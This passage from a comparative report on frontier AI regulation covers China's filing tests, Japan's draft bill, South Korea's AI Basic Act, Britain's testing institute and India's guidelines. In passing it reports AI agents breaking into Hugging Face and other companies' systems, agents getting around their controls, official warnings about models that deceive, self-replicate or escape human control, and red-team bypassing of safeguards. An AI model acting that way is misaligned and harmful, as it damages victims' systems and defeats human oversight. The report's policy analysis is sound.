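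Another panel met on 24 November to discuss how much of the licensed professions' work AI may do and who is responsible when an AI agent makes a contract, such as an order that exceeds its user's budget. 日本時事新聞 reported that the panel aims to settle its basic approach by the end of the year. On 27 November, the same day as the outline, the government's Regulatory Reform Council put self-driving taxis and the use of AI in licensed professions on its agenda. The council expects to report around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始* (2026).

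In July, parliament passed a law that makes it easier to use personal data for AI development while strengthening safeguards against misuse, as Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reported.

The government has practical reasons for all this. It sees more to gain from AI in health care and transport, where labour shortages are severe, than in offices that already use it. In a July 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, 46.8% of those in information and communications said their workplace used or was testing generative AI, compared with 12.4% in logistics and transport and 8.9% in health and social care. These figures come from a Cabinet Office paper, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026).

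Most of these changes do not conflict with the proposed safety duties. A rule about how many doctors must read a scan has little to do with whether a general-purpose model can help someone attack a power grid. But both policies affect AI agents. As the government lets agents sign contracts and handle payments, a model that behaves unexpectedly could do more damage. The October discussion paper therefore recommended securing the whole system around an agent, including its identity checks, permissions and activity logs. The working group's draft applies to the model's provider and would leave many of those precautions to guidelines and to the businesses that use agents.

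### What is undecided

The working group's draft contains no penalty figures. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported that a company could be fined up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order, and that individuals could face up to a year in prison. These figures need confirmation because the article appeared on Paktechstan, a small technology site, and Jiji Press gave no such figures. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant Strafen für Anbieter von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, also described penalties for companies that do not comply with the authorities.

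If the reported maximum fine is right, it is lower than California's $1 million and would do little to deter a large developer. The threat of prison might deter one, depending on whom the law held responsible. Faisal also reported that officials could inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. That power would matter more than the fine, because it would let officials check a company's answers themselves.

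The level of capability that would trigger the duties, the amount of use in Japan, AISI's new role and the start date for any duties are all undecided. Kyodo reported that the government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of 2026. Jiji Press reported that the government wanted to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet, but gave no date. The 2025 Act passed three months after the Cabinet approved it, but a bill with penalties for foreign companies may take longer. Until it passes, Japanese officials can only make requests of companies.

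## China: filing before public release

China already has binding rules for generative AI, with the kind of penalties Japan is still drafting. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must normally assess the service's safety and file it with the state. But the checks mostly concern the chatbot's answers, and they don't cover models that developers keep in-house.

China regulates AI through separate laws, regulations and mandatory national standards rather than a single AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

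### The interim measures of 2023

The main rules for chatbots are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content, including through an API. They set no compute threshold, so the same rules apply to a start-up's homework app and a frontier model.

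Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep their services from producing prohibited content, including incitement to subversion or separatism, obscenity, false information and anything that harms the nation's image. They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect personal data. The provider is legally responsible as the producer of the content, even when a user requested it. If the provider discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities.

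The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. Officials can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Most penalties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can also have a foreign service blocked.

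### What a provider must do before launch

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general chatbot easily meets this test because huge numbers of people can discuss the news with it. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms use the same test, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules by the law firm Han Kun. Article 17 does not specify that the filing must come before launch, but in practice the CAC treats a completed filing as a condition of public release, which makes it much like a licence.

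TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity, set out the tests in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard with the same basic approach replaced that document in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the provider does the assessment itself or hires someone else to do it. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and 96% must be acceptable. They then put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions come from a bank covering 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic discrimination, and breaches of privacy and commercial secrets.

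The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so that a company cannot pass by making the model refuse anything political.

The provider submits its results through the provincial office of the CAC, which can run its own tests. The national CAC then completes the filing. A company that builds an app by calling a model already on file only has to register with the local office. Once an app is live, it must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

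By 31 October 2026, providers had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to a notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. The procedure evidently doesn't stop Chinese companies from launching many products, though the totals don't cover failed applications or approval times.

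Officials also act against services after launch. In the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly review by the law firm Merits & Tree. That is far more enforcement than there has been under any Western frontier law, but the campaign targeted AI products in general, not only frontier models.

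### Why the rules act at release

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese company could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and spend a year using it to write code and design the next model without filing anything under the measures. It would have to submit an assessment to the state only when it turned the model into a public service. Under SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act, its safety duties would have begun by the start of training.

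The measures affect training indirectly. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, and improve the accuracy and diversity of their data. A company that plans a public launch has to consider these rules early, because replacing bad training data later is expensive. But the measures don't require the company to protect the unfinished model from theft or to be able to shut it down.

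Officials may well know more about a big laboratory than the measures require it to report, since the Chinese state has many informal ways of influencing companies. The exemption matters because it leaves officials to rely on those informal channels, with no reporting duty that an outsider could check.

The measures regulate services, and publishing a model's weights is not obviously a service. A chatbot built on those weights needs a filing in China, but someone abroad can download the model and run it without a filing.

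### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

Since 1 September 2025, China has also required providers to attach visible or audible labels to AI-generated content that might mislead people, and to put hidden information about its origin in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check the metadata and warn users. A provider can supply content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a record for at least six months. The labelling rules help people recognise a faked video of a politician, but have little effect on whether a model can help someone attack a power grid.

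The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, as Merits & Tree's January issue noted. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, described the law's new clause on AI as a sign of continued policy attention. The clause commits the state to support AI research, computing power and training data, and to strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives developers no new duty. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the law to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The increase affects chatbots because the interim measures borrow their penalties from that law.

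### Content and catastrophe

Harmful content and catastrophic risk overlap a little. A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb passes a content check and is also somewhat safer. But the filing tests are a poor way to look for catastrophic risks because the pass mark is 90%, so a chatbot could give 80 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for clumsy remarks about history, but it would be reckless for instructions on making a pathogen, where a single accurate answer might be enough for someone to make it.

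The tests also consist of questions and answers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage through a long series of actions, and no list of questions would have revealed that they could do this. A filter that blocks forbidden topics also does not stop an agent from getting around its controls.

In the general provisions of its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for misuse in making malware, biological weapons or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these risks.

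### Frameworks, standards and company promises

The committee's guidance goes much further. It published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it every September since. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second version as evidence of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open models. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that version contained more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, such as being able to return to an earlier version of the model during development.

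The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed human foresight and control. The framework includes a principle on preventing loss of control, a scheme for grading risks, a long annex on agents, and guidelines for research and development, the stage that the interim measures exempt. Yet its opening principles call promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

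The framework is not binding. According to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), its purpose is to build consensus and improve the ability to deal with risks. However, the committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance, and a company has good reason to take the CAC's advice seriously if it needs the CAC to accept its next chatbot, but less reason if it never releases its model.

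Other official bodies have addressed frontier risks unevenly. Concordia AI found that a standard for AI emergencies did not explicitly cover these risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* described a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In 2026 a standards body mapped 11 threats from AI agents and proposed eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

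In 2025, 18 Chinese companies disclosed how they were carrying out a set of AI Safety Commitments, which Bird & Bird's *China TMT Bi Monthly Update July and August 2025 Issue* (2025) classed as self-governance. Unlike safety frameworks under SB 53, these commitments are not legally enforceable.

Some companies have nevertheless held back models voluntarily. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking abilities, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay gives defenders time to fix software flaws, but Z.ai was free to end this one.

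| Instrument | Main concern | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures, 2023 | Content, data and users' rights | Yes, if they serve the public |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Showing that content is AI-generated | Yes, for public services |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Promotion and state supervision of AI | No, it directs the state |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | A wide range, including loss of control | No |
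| AI Safety Commitments | Companies' own safety practices | No |

### What officials announced in November 2026

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive AI law. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Companies would be encouraged to disclose risks promptly and report incidents and software flaws themselves, according to 每经网's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), a business news report. To limit the burden on companies, the agency plans transition periods, regular reviews of the rules, and sandboxes in which they can test products under supervision.

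Standards for the whole life cycle could matter a lot because they could cover training and internal use. But Wang announced a policy, not a law, and standards can be voluntary. Officials had made similar promises before. The justice minister spoke in March of speeding up research on AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), and Wang promised faster legislation in July. Several groups of legal scholars, including ones at Nanjing University and Zhejiang University, have published draft AI laws, but these have no official force.

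Two weeks later, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, printed a much starker warning. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website on 27 November kept the passage.

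Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Most of the essay is about global governance, including complaints about export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials to discuss extinction openly, which could influence a future law, but it does not require developers to do anything differently.

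### Promotion alongside control

China promotes AI at least as eagerly as Japan does. In July 2026, Wang listed five aims for the industry under the new five-year plan, starting with innovation and wider use and ending with safety, 每经网 reported that month. The government wants to use its "AI Plus" programme to spread AI across the economy, prioritising dangerous or exhausting work such as mining and disaster relief. It is building national centres to trial AI in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, according to Yicai's report on the programme.

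The filing system leaves plenty of room to develop and use AI. It mainly controls services for the public, where the Party worries about information it cannot supervise. A mining company that uses AI to steer its machines does not have to file under the interim measures, because it is not offering a service to the public. Laboratories can experiment under the research exemption, and app makers can build on a filed model without repeating the whole assessment. The interim measures also give equal weight to development and security, and encourage work on chips, algorithms and shared computing power.

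The two policies are harder to reconcile for frontier AI. Leaving research unregulated speeds up innovation, but the loss of control that TC260 warns about could happen during research, before there is a product to file.

### Is China stricter or looser than the West?

The argument that China is stricter rests on its filing requirement. China's regulator can keep a public chatbot off the market until it is satisfied, whereas neither California nor the EU requires official approval before launch. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website after the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan (2026) criticised the EU for regulating so strictly that it hindered innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety, implying that China has found the right balance.

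The evidence suggests that China regulates frontier risk less strictly than the EU or California. It has no equivalent of the EU's duty to reduce severe risks or of California's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and its filing tests would not reliably detect a catastrophic risk. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which may explain why they have been in less of a hurry to write such a duty.

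There is less agreement about where China is heading. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" of AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he was using the term as safety researchers do, to express concern about models pursuing the wrong goals. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor issue. Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* essay support her view, but so far they are only statements of concern.

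China could tighten its rules faster than most Western governments. It already has a regulator that examines services before launch, and the tests are set out in a technical standard, which officials can revise without passing a law. They could add tests for whether models help with weapons or agents escape their controls, and set a much higher pass mark. Regulating models that companies use only in-house would require a new rule, because Article 2 excludes them from the measures.

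## South Korea, the United Kingdom and India

South Korea, the United Kingdom and India all want to promote AI but have some concern about its most capable forms, and they have responded differently. South Korea passed one statute that both promotes AI and imposes safety duties. The United Kingdom set up a government institute that tests frontier models with the companies' consent. India published guidelines and relies on existing laws for enforcement.

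### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes the Act as a political bargain. The Ministry of Science and ICT mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting the industry, and its officials hinted that they had to include regulation to win over citizens' groups and progressive legislators. An earlier bill containing the principle "allow first, regulate later" lapsed after those groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the Assembly dropped the principle from the Act. Park is not a neutral observer, because he chaired the group whose draft became the prototype for the government's plan to amend the Act.

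The Act's contents fit his account. The official English headings from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) list 17 articles on developing AI and its industry, including training data, start-ups, data centres and skilled workers. Six articles contain the duties on companies.

The parts of the law that promote AI have kept growing. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) described a scheme, due to start in July 2026, to identify AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that a further amendment in October required government-funded projects to share their AI training data through a national hub.

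The duties depend on the kind of AI and on where the company is based:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI | Tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, and label its output |
| Providers of high-impact AI, used in fields such as energy, health care, hiring, lending and transport | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records |
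| Developers of high-performance AI, above a compute threshold | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report to the ministry |
| Large foreign providers with no office in Korea | Appoint a domestic representative |

The labelling rules depend on whether the content stays within the service. A logo or pop-up notice may be enough for content shown inside a chatbot or game. According to Digital Today, if users can download or share the content, the provider must either label it visibly or audibly, or put a machine-readable mark in the file and tell the user. A realistic deepfake needs a label that people can recognise.

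The South Korean government interprets the Act's definition of high-impact AI much more narrowly than the wording suggests. The definition, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, covers systems in the listed fields that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials had fully automated systems in mind and thought no service in Korea qualified, although highly autonomous cars might later. On that reading, a bank could probably avoid the duties by having an employee approve each loan that its AI recommends.

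Park found another gap in who the law protects. The ministry's rules treat a bank that buys a loan-scoring system as a "user", which the system's developer must protect, but they don't treat the person applying for the loan as one. The Act protects such people only through its provision on impact assessments, and providers are just required to "make efforts" to carry out those assessments, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

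### The safety duty for frontier models

The Act left the compute threshold for high-performance AI to a decree, which set it at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California. To fall under the duty, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. Digital Today reported that a system must meet all the conditions.

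A developer whose system qualifies must look for risks, reduce them and have a way to manage incidents. The ministry's draft notice on safety also set deadlines for reporting, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. This safety duty goes further than California's SB 53, but it probably does not apply before training. Read literally, it applies to systems that have already used 10^26 operations, so a developer could complete most of a training run before the duty began.

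In January 2026, the South Korean government believed that no existing model, domestic or foreign, met the conditions. Epoch AI estimates that the first model had met the compute condition of 10^26 operations almost a year earlier, so the government either did not accept such outside estimates or thought the largest models failed another condition. If they failed another, it was presumably the one about fundamental rights, since the leading models plainly use state-of-the-art technology. That condition is vague enough for the ministry to include or exclude almost any general-purpose model.

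The January assessment is therefore a poor guide to the current situation. At least some current models very probably meet the compute criterion, and whether they fall under the duty depends on how the ministry applies the other criteria.

Officials also wrongly called the Act the first in the world to impose safety duties on frontier AI. The EU's duties had applied since August 2025.

### Fines and the grace period

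A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in Korea over three months. The requirement can also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order. The representative gives officials someone to contact. Japan's working group worried about lacking such a contact when it considered how to enforce rules abroad.

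The ministry can inspect companies and order them to suspend or correct their activities, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Jie reported that the ministry would fine companies only if they ignored an order. But the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026), described the fine as a penalty for breaching the duties themselves, such as the duty to notify users.

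The duties apply, but the ministry promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death or a violation of human rights. That grace period ends in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for an extension because the government had not settled some of the detailed standards. As of 9 December the government had not announced a decision.

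### Objections from both sides

Companies mostly complain that they cannot tell what the Act requires. By late September, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online inquiries, 212 of them about transparency, according to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). A developer quoted by the employers' federation said firms that built systems to provisional standards might have to rebuild them later. Small firms seemed especially unprepared. In a survey presented in January, only 2% of 101 start-ups said they had a plan and were preparing to comply.

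These are good reasons to give small firms more time to label images, but they have little to do with frontier developers, because a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford legal advice. The government could extend the grace period for small firms without extending it for frontier developers.

American critics objected to the draft rules. The trade association CCIA (2025) raised concerns about transparency, impact assessments and how the ministry would decide which systems were high-impact. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called compute thresholds and labelling "blunt" obligations and preferred oversight based on performance. Its criticism of compute thresholds has some merit, but the decree added other conditions, so compute alone does not bring a developer under the safety duty.

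In October 2026 another business group, the Federation of Korean Industries, asked for 19 changes. One complaint was that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI for customers, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). The complaint is reasonable for an office chatbot, but a general exemption for internal use would also exempt frontier laboratories' internal models, which outsiders know least about.

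Citizens' groups think the Act is too weak. Park names four that campaigned for a law closer to the EU's, with bans on some uses of AI. When the Act took effect, they said it ignored people's safety and human rights. The Human Rights Commission had also urged caution about postponing enforcement. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, said in ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) that Korea lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is responsible and compensating the victim when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

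The government is leaning towards the companies' view. On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. It made an exception for cases where misuse of AI threatens lives or basic rights and existing law is inadequate, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee also created a task force on superintelligence, which must propose ten additions to the national AI plan by June 2027.

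A study group set up by the ministry reached a similar conclusion after about eight months. Its draft would clarify the Act's definitions, keep regulation to a minimum and rely on current law and guidelines for AI agents, according to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥* (2026). Members agreed on this partly because they had seen no particular problems from the spread of AI so far. That is a weak basis for a policy on frontier models after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, even if the break-ins happened elsewhere.

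A bill introduced in August by Kim Seong-won, an opposition member, would go further by letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that it was one of nine amendments proposed in about six weeks.

South Korea imposes a safety duty on frontier AI and can order a company to stop, but its penalties are small. The maximum fine is about 0.03% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the chip time in a training run of 10^26 operations. A developer that wants to keep its Korean customers may obey an order anyway, but the fine adds almost no incentive.

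### Britain's tests by agreement

Britain has no general AI statute. In a 2023 white paper, which Park quotes, the government promised to regulate "based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications". Existing regulators apply a set of common principles in their own fields, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This leaves no regulator clearly responsible for a general-purpose model before someone puts it to a particular use.

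The AI Security Institute partly fills that gap. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025. It belongs to the science and technology department and employs technical researchers to study what frontier models can do. It is not a regulator, and the developer still decides whether to release a model.

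The institute tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology, chemistry and hacking, and for signs that a model could escape human control. Some tests are sets of questions, while in others the model works as an agent on a longer task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. Researchers also attack the model's safeguards to see how much effort it takes to get help that the model is supposed to refuse.

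For these tests, the institute needs more access than an ordinary customer has. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it could have done so. With a version that has no safeguards, they can measure that ability directly and then test the safeguards separately. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described giving the institute this kind of access, along with information about how their safeguards worked.

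The arrangement has produced useful results. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In a report published in December 2025, the institute said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The time its experts needed to do so rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. These findings are much more convincing than the same claims would be in a company's own safety report.

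But all this depends on the company's consent. The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model, provide a version without safeguards, or allow enough time for tests before a launch. It also cannot demand access to models that a company uses only in-house, or order a developer to fix a problem or delay a release. It can download open-weight models without permission, but only after their public release.

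Companies that cooperate with the institute get expert testing that they might struggle to arrange themselves, and a good relationship with a government that may later regulate them. These incentives are weakest when a company is in a hurry or expects bad results, which is when an independent test would be most valuable. Cooperation was also slow to start. In April 2024, months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given the institute access to models before release.

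### The promised frontier bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After it won the election, the King's Speech, which sets out a British government's planned legislation, mentioned requirements for these developers but did not name a bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the planned law would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

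The government then delayed the frontier rules. During 2025 ministers discussed a broader bill that might also cover copyright, but by the end of the year they had not published a draft of the rules. Park's 2026 comparison still places Britain among the countries that regulate AI by context, and the Center for Data Innovation's count of frontier statutes that August included none from Britain. The count is imperfect evidence because it also left out South Korea's Act.

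A narrow bill could have done a lot with Britain's existing institute. It already has the testers and methods, which take years to build, while Japan is still planning to expand its much smaller institute. Parliament would need to require companies to provide a model on request, set a deadline and penalize refusal. Companies could reasonably ask for strict security in return, because a government laboratory with access to many unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies.

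British regulators already have compulsory powers over companies in other areas. The data protection regulator, for example, can demand information and impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. But its powers concern personal data, and the British government cannot compel a company to let the AI Security Institute test whether a model can design a weapon.

### India's guidelines

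India's electronics and IT ministry took a stricter approach in March 2024, when it told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to the Indian public. It removed the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors protested.

The ministry's India AI Governance Guidelines, published on 5 November 2025, take the opposite approach. Their general policy, as quoted by Park, leaves each use of AI to the regulator for that field and sets no rules for the technology itself. One of their principles puts innovation ahead of restraint. They also recommend a group to coordinate policy across government, a committee of experts, a larger role for India's AI safety institute, and a national database of AI incidents. Companies would make voluntary commitments.

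India's guidelines conclude that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, mainly because laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already apply to many harms. For example, using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is already fraud. A new AI offence would add little unless the police had trouble applying the existing one. The guidelines therefore recommend timely and consistent enforcement of existing laws.

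India also has economic reasons for this choice. The government wants AI in farming, health care and public services, and subsidises computing power for Indian companies that could not otherwise afford it. Most developers near the frontier are foreign, so a strict law might impose costs on Indian companies that use AI while doing little to make an American or Chinese laboratory safer.

These arguments are good for ordinary uses of AI but weaker for frontier models. India's central bank can tell banks how to use a chatbot, but it is not equipped to find out whether the underlying model can attack a power grid. Criminal law can punish someone who uses a model in an attack, if the police can find them. It does not require the developer to check beforehand whether the model could be used that way.

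India's rules on cyber incidents also rely mainly on victims to report attacks. Since 2022 companies have had to report many kinds of attack to the national response agency within six hours of noticing them, which is much faster than California's 15 days. If an AI agent broke into an Indian company's network, the government could therefore learn of the break-in quickly, but the victim might not know that an AI agent was responsible or which company had built it.

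India has since tightened its rules on AI-generated content. Amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 require platforms to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video, and cut the time for removing unlawful material after an official or court order from 36 hours to three. The rules are binding, and a company that breaks them can lose its protection from liability for what users post. Like China's labelling rules, they do little about frontier risks.

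The guidelines cite "the current assessment of risks" as the reason for rejecting a new law, which leaves room to change course. That assessment predates the break-ins of summer 2026, which are good evidence for revising it. Under the guidelines, India still has no duty specific to frontier models, and developers don't have to test these models for catastrophic risks, or tell the government about those risks, before offering them to Indian users.

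## One model and one incident under each set of rules

A hypothetical company had $2 billion in revenue last year and trains two general-purpose models that it offers worldwide. Training Model A takes 9 × 10^25 operations, and training Model B takes 3 × 10^26. Model A is above the EU's compute threshold but below the 10^26 threshold that California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use. Model B is above both. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

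| Rules | Model A | Model B | Who may stop a release | Maximum penalty for this company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | | | |
| EU | Risk duties | Risk duties | European Commission | $60 million (3% of turnover) |
| California, SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Disclosure duties | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea | Labelling | Labelling, and a safety duty if the ministry finds that it meets every condition | Science ministry, by order | About $20,000 |
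| China | Filing | Filing | Cyberspace Administration | About $1.4 million under the Cybersecurity Law, or suspension |
| Japan, 2025 Act | Duty to cooperate | Duty to cooperate | Nobody | None |
| United Kingdom | No frontier duty | No frontier duty | Nobody | None |
| India | Labelling | Labelling | Nobody, on frontier grounds | No frontier penalty |
| **Enacted, not yet applicable** | | | | |
| New York, from January 2027 | Not a frontier model | Disclosure duties | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
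| Illinois, in stages from January 2027 | Not a frontier model | Disclosure duties and audits | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Vetoed** | | | | |
| California, SB 1047 | Not covered | Safety duties | The developer had to hold back a dangerous model, and a court could enforce this | $21 million, then $63 million |

The SB 1047 figures use Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, at which the chip time for Model B costs $210 million. If the price of computing had fallen by more than half by the time training started, Model B would have cost under $100 million and the bill would not have covered it.

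Model A falls just below SB 53's compute threshold for a frontier model. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so slightly more than 10^25 further operations, about 11% of the original run, would make it one. The law's whistleblower rules already cover Model A. According to the statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these rules apply to any company that has trained a frontier model and protect reports about danger from any of its general-purpose models. A safety employee could therefore report a catastrophic risk from Model A under these rules because the company also built Model B.

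In the EU, the company could argue that Model A is no longer among the most advanced models. The company's Model B, trained with more than three times the compute, would be useful evidence.

### From planning to release

The next table follows Model B through its life. It includes two proposals, neither of which is law.

| Rules | Before training | Internal use | Release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
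| **In force** | | | | |
| EU | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Assess and reduce risks, and secure the model; contested if it never goes on sale | Complete a full risk assessment and send a model report | Monitor the model and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Publish a transparency report | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
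| South Korea | Nothing | Reduce risks, if the model qualifies | Label output | Manage and report incidents, if the model qualifies |
| China | Use lawful data, if planning a public launch | Nothing | Pass a security assessment and complete a filing | Stop and report illegal output |
| Japan, 2025 Act | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Cooperate with inquiries |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Voluntary testing | Voluntary testing | Nothing specific |
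| India | Nothing | Nothing | Label realistic synthetic media | Nothing specific to frontier models |
| **Enacted, not yet applicable** | | | | |
| New York | File a disclosure statement, if developing the model there | Much as in California | File the statement, if not already filed, and publish a transparency report | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois | File a disclosure statement | Much as in California | Much as in California | Report within 72 hours; yearly audit from 2028 |
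| **Proposed** | | | | |
| California, AB 1 | Nothing, though the state could suspend a training run | Assess catastrophic risk first | Assess catastrophic risk first | Report within 24 hours |
| Japan, November draft | Nothing | No clear duty | Take safety measures | Report serious harm and obey orders |
| **Vetoed** | | | | |
| California, SB 1047 | Have security, a shutdown method and a safety protocol ready | Assess the model first, except for testing | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Report within 72 hours; yearly audit |

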